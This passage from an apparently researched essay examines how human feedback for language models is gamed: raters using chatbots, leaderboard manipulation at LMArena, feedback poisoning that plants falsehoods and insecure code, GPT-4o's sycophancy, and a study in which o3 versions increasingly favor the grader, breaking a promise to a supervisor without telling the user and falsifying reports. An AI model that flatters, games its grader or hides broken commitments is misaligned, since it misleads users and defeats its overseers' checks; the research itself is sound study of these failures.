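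*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) adapts peer prediction to cases without a right answer. Its method checks whether workers' answers contain information that sampled AI answers don't. A rater who copies a chatbot adds no such information, but an honest rater who agrees with the chatbot may not seem to add much either.

### How well the models fit real raters

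The lies in these examples require different amounts of knowledge. An and Du note that raters become strategic once they understand the aggregation rule, but most paid raters have little chance to learn it. Katya, the former journalist described earlier, didn't know whose model she was helping to train. To lie usefully in the A, B, C example, she would need to know that B was A's main rival and that C had no chance. Exaggerating takes no such knowledge, because anyone who wants a model to favor one political side can choose that side's answer every time, however bad it is.

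Real raters also have mixed motives. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that raters care only about the policy, while Chen and colleagues assume that they care only about pay. A contractor comparing summaries probably cares little about the finished model, so low effort is the more likely problem. People in a public consultation have more at stake. If companies gave raters authority over political controversies, as Coyne recommends, raters would have more reason to misreport. There is little evidence of such misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues say that raters might push their own political narratives but don't document a case. Hao and Duan cite weather forecasters who may exaggerate the chance of rain to gain influence.

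A rater's influence depends on the size of the pool. If 24 of InstructGPT's roughly 40 contractors had supported A and the other 16 had supported B, nine liars would have been enough to make A win. With the same split among Community Alignment's 3,603 raters, it would take 721. These figures hold only if every rater judges every subject. A rater who supplies most of the comparisons on a narrow topic could change the model's answers on that topic.

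Groups can also manipulate rules that no individual can manipulate alone. Suppose three raters use the median method with two features, humor and formality. The first has weights of +5 and −1, the second −1 and +5, and the third −1 and −1. Both medians are −1, so the model avoids both features. If the first two agree to report a positive weight on each other's favorite feature, both medians become positive, and each goes from losing 4 points to gaining 4. The third goes from gaining 2 to losing 2. Total welfare rises from −6 to +6 because the outcome now reflects the strong preferences that the median ignored. A similar deal could just as easily let two raters with mild preferences override a third who cares a great deal.

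## Gaming of feedback in deployed systems

The theorems on misreporting describe raters who work out how a lie will change the result. Journalists and researchers who look at deployed systems mostly find simpler behavior. Some paid raters have a chatbot do their work. Some companies enter many models in a public vote and publish only the best score. Training can also teach a model to give answers that people like even when the answers are bad.

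### Paid raters who use AI

In *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) of the news site 404 Media reported that several contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. Cox spoke to three contractors and obtained internal documents, one of which indicates that these projects can involve more than ten thousand people. Two of the three said that employers had dismissed people for using AI. One contractor admitted using it and shared what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor told Cox that its contracts forbid the use of language models and that it immediately removes anyone it catches using them.

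On one OpenAI project, contractors read real users' conversations and rate ChatGPT's responses, partly to check that they aren't too flattering. If a rater on such a project has a chatbot choose the ratings, OpenAI gets a chatbot's judgment instead of the human judgment it paid for.

Other contractors review the raters' work. They look for repeated words, punctuation typical of AI, such as too many em dashes, and suspiciously fast completion. One internal document forbids reviewers to use AI-detection software, which it describes as unreliable, or to use AI themselves, even for translation. Reviewers also must not tell raters what made them suspicious, because raters could then hide it better, but this makes it harder for honest raters to defend themselves. Most of these signs appear in written feedback, so it is hard to detect a rater who asks a chatbot which of two responses is better,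 waits a minute and clicks.

These accounts, backed by documents, are good evidence that some raters use AI and that employers dismiss people for it. They can't show how common AI use is. One contractor said that "tons" had been caught in a group of thousands, but gave no count, and the people who talk to a reporter aren't a random sample of the workforce. The number of dismissals is also a poor measure of AI use, because reviewers miss some of it and may accuse some honest people. For example, reviewers would flag 95 of 1,000 raters if 100 used AI and the reviewers caught half of them and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. They would also flag 95 if 400 raters used AI and they caught a fifth of them and wrongly flagged 2.5% of the rest.

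Earlier estimates came from controlled tasks. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated that 33% to 46% of the 44 Mechanical Turk workers who summarized research abstracts for them had used a language model. In a follow-up the same year, the estimate was about 30%, and it fell by roughly half when the researchers asked workers not to use AI and made copying and pasting harder. Writing a summary gives people more reason to use a chatbot than choosing between two responses does, so these figures don't apply to preference comparisons.

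A fourth contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox that they sometimes chose responses at random and sometimes deliberately picked the worst one, but doubted that it mattered with hundreds of others rating. That doubt is reasonable if the sabotage is scattered. If careful raters choose the better response 80% of the time and one rater in 100 always reverses that choice, the better response still wins 79.4% of comparisons. Copying from AI could do more damage, even though it is less malicious. Raters who consult the same chatbot will reproduce its biases, so their errors lean in one direction and don't cancel out.

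### Who volunteers a vote

Companies know who their paid raters are, but users who click a thumbs-up button select themselves, first by using the product and then by choosing to click.

Differences in how often people vote can reverse a result even if every vote is honest. Suppose 1,000 people receive a frank answer, which pleases 800 of them, and another 1,000 receive a flattering answer, which pleases 600. Of the people who are pleased, 1% click thumbs-up on the frank answer and 4% on the flattering one. Of the people displeased by either answer, 2% click thumbs-down.

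| Answer | People pleased | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Share of votes that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 80% | 8 | 4 | 67% |
| Flattering | 60% | 24 | 8 | 75% |

The flattering answer wins the vote even though fewer people liked it. Adding a million more users would make the result more precise without correcting the error. Weighting the votes by age or country would help only if those traits explained who votes. The developer could instead ask a random sample of users for their opinion and follow up with those who don't reply.

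Users also give feedback in conversation, by praising an answer or complaining about it. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labeled every user message after the first in 109 conversations from two public collections. From the fifth user message on, nearly all the messages contained feedback, mostly requests to fix or clarify something, and praise was rare. In a larger sample labeled by a language model, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In examples the researchers read, users tended to praise a model for going along with an inappropriate request, and some used praise to get it to go further.

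The larger sample is weak evidence because the labeling model was inaccurate. On the hand-labeled conversations, it detected only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of what it flagged wasn't feedback. But the examples show why developers can't treat praise as proof of a good response. Liu and colleagues found that training toward praised responses and away from criticized ones can make a model worse. Using the content of complaints improved results on short questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

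### Unequal testing at Chatbot Arena

Votes on the public site LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, affect companies' publicity and funding as well as their training data. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about two million of the site's comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that the site had let a few companies test many private versions of a model at once and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025. The researchers saw no private models from academic labs in that period.

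Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result, because each score is partly luck:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(\hat\beta_1,\dots,\hat\beta_N)\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\hat\beta_k\big].$$

Here $\hat\beta_k$ is the measured score of version $k$, and $N$ is the number of versions. To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points each, so chance easily explains the gap. With margins that wide, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 22 points above the model's true score on average.

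A company's versions usually differ. The researchers entered two versions that had looked similarly good in their own tests, and these scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Votes after release should gradually remove the luck from a score, but not a version's real advantage in pleasing the site's voters, which private testing lets a company select for.

The site also gave some companies far more data than others. The researchers estimate that Google's models received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's received 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) shared 29.7%. To measure the effect of this data, the researchers trained a model on mixtures containing different amounts of it. The model's win rate on a test built from similar prompts rose from 23.5% with no data from the site to 49.9% when the site supplied 70% of the training data. Other tests showed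 limited benefits, so much of the gain was skill at the kind of question the site's visitors ask.

Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which enters its own models and had complained to LMArena about how rarely they appeared. LMArena has published a response, and the extent of the problems is disputed. Under the proposed reforms, which would suit any public ranking, companies would not be able to withdraw a score after submitting a model, and each could test only a few versions at a time, for example three.

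### Two votes out of 57,477

The top place in a ranking can depend on very few votes, even when nobody cheats. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change a ranking. In an older Chatbot Arena dataset, removing two of the 57,477 votes (0.003%) changed which model came first.

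The two votes were the worst case, because a search algorithm picked them for their effect on the ranking. In both, a version of GPT-4 had lost to a model ranked below 40th. In a Bradley-Terry fit, if a model should win 90% of its comparisons with a weak opponent, one loss lowers its score nine times as much as one win raises it. Removing the two losses moved that version into first place, ahead of another version of GPT-4 with a nearly equal score.

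Other rankings also look fragile under the same check. Removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team in a ranking based on NBA results. By contrast, Huang and colleagues had to remove 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.74%, to change the leader on MT-bench, where experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions. They suggest that the difference comes from the use of experts and the quality of the questions. MT-bench also ranked only six models, which makes a near-tie at the top less likely. This fragility is a good reason to ignore tiny leads, but it doesn't show that a whole ranking is noise.

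### Manipulated votes and poisoned feedback

Someone can raise a model's place on a public leaderboard by manipulating votes, choosing prompts that favor it, or entering extra models. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) studied these methods in *Leaderboard Hacking*, using a public set of about 100,000 LMArena votes on 55 models. Each method could raise at least one model by 15 to 20 places, and combining two of them raised one model by 45. The largest effects required manipulated votes or prompts equal to about 10% of the data, but a rise of two or three places often took less than 2%.

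For ethical reasons, the researchers didn't try any of this on the live site. The main results for dishonest votes also assume that the voter can recognize the anonymous models. The number of manipulated votes needed grows roughly in proportion to the total. LMArena's main text ranking has more than five million votes, so 2% would be about 100,000. Huang's team reports that earlier work by Min and colleagues found that a few hundred votes among 1.7 million could change the top rankings. The number needed depends greatly on how close neighboring models' scores are, since a small change in score can move a model past several others.

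Site operators can defend against gaming by verifying accounts, limiting how fast people vote, looking for voters whose choices always help one model, and refusing many similar entries from one source. They can also group prompts by language or subject and give each group equal weight, which helps against campaigns that need no false votes because they flood the site with favorable prompts.

Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the aggregation rule. A Bradley-Terry ranking inherits the Borda count's sensitivity to extra alternatives, so they reduced the influence of wins by low-ranked models. A win by model $m$ counts with weight

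$$w_m = (1-\beta) + \frac{\beta}{r(m)},$$

where $r(m)$ is the model's rank by head-to-head results, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\beta = 0.75$, a win by the top model has a weight of 1 and a win by the tenth has a weight of 0.325. The correction cut the largest rise that extra entries could produce from 15 places to 8. The average rise barely changed, going from 2.74 places to 2.81, so small manipulations would still work. National elections offer a comparison. Kiribati has used the ordinary Borda count and Nauru uses a version with weights of this kind, and political scientists found that the same tactics seemed far less effective in Nauru.

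False feedback can do more harm when a company trains on it. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested what a malicious user with only a normal account could achieve by sending prompts and rating the model's responses. They trained small open models on 2,000 ratings, 10% of them malicious. The model picked a false statement about an invented animal in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and in up to 65% afterward. Its scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed, so a routine check of ability wouldn't reveal the damage.

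The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. At similar volumes of false ratings, it reverted to its earlier answers. Even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious, it repeated the planted falsehoods in only 16% of answers. Computer code was the exception, with an insecure pattern appearing in 60% of the model's solutions. The researchers suggest that training strengthens an existing tendency more easily than it replaces a fact. The effects were also smaller than these figures when the model was trained with DPO.

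Adding honest feedback weakened the attack but didn't stop it. In the multiple-choice test about false financial news, 100 malicious ratings among 10,000 honest ones still raised the success rate from 34% to 73%. Honest ratings on other subjects don't contradict the false ones, so a company can't rely on having many users to protect it. Limiting how many ratings each account can contribute on one subject, and checking clusters of unusual feedback before training, would address the problem more directly. Hillel and colleagues didn't test these measures, and commercial systems may already have safeguards that small open models lack.

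### Estimating each user's reliability

A company can't easily test its users with planted questions, because users write their own prompts. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose inferring each user's reliability from ordinary comparisons. The company draws the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other, and watches how often the user picks the stronger model's response. If $p$ is the share of people who would prefer response A to response B, user $j$ picks A with probability

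$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \eta_j\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right).$$

A user's attentiveness $\eta_j$ runs from 0 for someone who clicks at random to 1 for someone who judges carefully. Suppose careful users pick the stronger model's response 74% of the time. A user who picks it in 37 of 50 comparisons looks fully attentive, one who picks it in 31 looks half attentive, and one who picks it in 25 looks random. In practice, an algorithm estimates all users' attentiveness together, which makes estimates based on only a few clicks less extreme.

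Cai and Li simulated 400 users who made 50 comparisons each, using a reward model to stand in for careful judgment. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained on the rest with DPO. Compared with training on everyone, this raised the model's win rate against its starting version by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from equally strong models, filtering had no effect on the win rate, because attentive and careless users looked the same.

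The method would remove a saboteur who always picks the worse response, but not someone who lies on one topic and answers carefully on everything else. It may also remove honest dissenters. In its basic form, it assumes that all careful users prefer the stronger model at the same rate, which the company can estimate by having its own engineers or language experts judge some examples. If 20% of users read closely but pick each model half the time because they like the weaker model's plain style, they look the same as people who click at random. If everyone else is attentive, dropping the bottom 20% removes mostly this group. Cai and Li suggest sorting users into clusters when their preferences differ, which could protect the dissenters if the company has enough data to find them.

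### The GPT-4o update

Even when no one cheats, ordinary ratings can encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of honest, useful answers.

The best-known case is an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on April 27 and began restoring the previous version the next day.

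The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI initially assessed that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. A small change in how reward signals are weighted can have a large effect. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while users' clicks favor the flattering one by 3 points. If clicks have a weight of 20%, the frank answer leads by $0.8 \times 1 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points. At 30%, it trails by 0.2. With a drift penalty of $\tau = 0.1$ and a starting model that favors neither, this change in weight reduces the share of frank answers from 88% to 12%.

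Before OpenAI released the update, some of its expert testers said the model felt slightly off. But the standard evaluations looked good, though none of those used to approve a release measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update based on the users' response and later called this the wrong decision. It promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about behavior block a launch even when the metrics look good.

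An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the model's flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to praise for a business plan and later lose their savings on it, but the rating stays in the data. The company's accounts are candid about its decisions, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the flattery. The update combined several changes, and OpenAI didn't publish a version of the model trained without the user ratings, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from them.

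Raters can also reward errors they fail to notice. In 2024, Wen and colleagues reported that RLHF had made a model better at convincing people that its answers were right without making it right more often. Their evaluators had only a few minutes for each answer and nothing to gain from misjudging. After RLHF, they approved wrong answers more often, by about 24 percentage points on reading questions and 18 on programming problems.

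### Models that follow the grader

Training might also teach a model the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. The grader is whatever process scores the model's outputs, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests. This strategy is hard to detect because a model that uses it behaves the same as one that follows its developers' wishes, as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

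Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the grader's preferences from the developers' by changing what a model believed about each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. A second copy learned the reverse. The documents put the two parties in conflict because a model that learns only about the grader might reasonably infer that its developers want the same thing.

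They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from early and late in a reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and could finish its programming task only by breaking the promise. The table shows how often the model broke it.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
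|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as a striking example, the late version wrote that the company's leadership treats broken commitments as failures. It then reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and broke its promise without telling the user. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern, as did harmless questions of programming style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 tests, the late version favored the grader more over users, developers or a fictional law, while its choices among those three changed much less.

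The trend is stronger evidence than the level at any one point. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right one, but the user-pleasing version appeared to lean slightly toward the grader on three of four tests. They think its training hadn't fully worked, and the original model already leaned that way. The evidence for an increase during o3's training was also mixed on two of the four main programming tests. The versions of o3 tested had no safety training, unlike the one OpenAI released.

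The grader here was automated, so any lesson for human feedback is an inference. In RLHF, the grader is a reward model that stands in for the raters. A model that had learned to follow its grader would give whatever answers it predicted the reward model would score highly. Those answers might be honest, flattering or suited to the raters' politics.

### What a representative pool would leave unsolved

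A broader rater pool corrects for differences between groups, but the errors in these cases may be common to all groups. If 60% of people in every country, age group and party prefer the flattering answer, then 60% of any mixture of those groups will also prefer it. Balancing the pool would help only to the extent that some groups are less easily flattered than others.

The test group that approved the GPT-4o update consisted of ChatGPT's own users, who presumably resembled the people affected far more than a vendor's workforce does. The warning came from a few expert testers who weren't a representative sample. OpenAI might have learned more by asking the same users again a month later, or by asking whether the advice was sound instead of whether they liked it. Similarly, a different mix of ages would not have given Wen's evaluators the extra time or better tools they needed to check answers.

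If a model has learned to follow its grader, a representative pool of raters changes what the grader rewards but not why the model complies. The model could treat every group's values with respect wherever it expects the raters' standard to apply, and behave differently where it expects to be scored by another standard. Its developers would see good results in every test that resembled training. To find the problem, they would have to vary what the model believes about its grader, as Højmark's team did, and check whether it still treats every group's values with respect.
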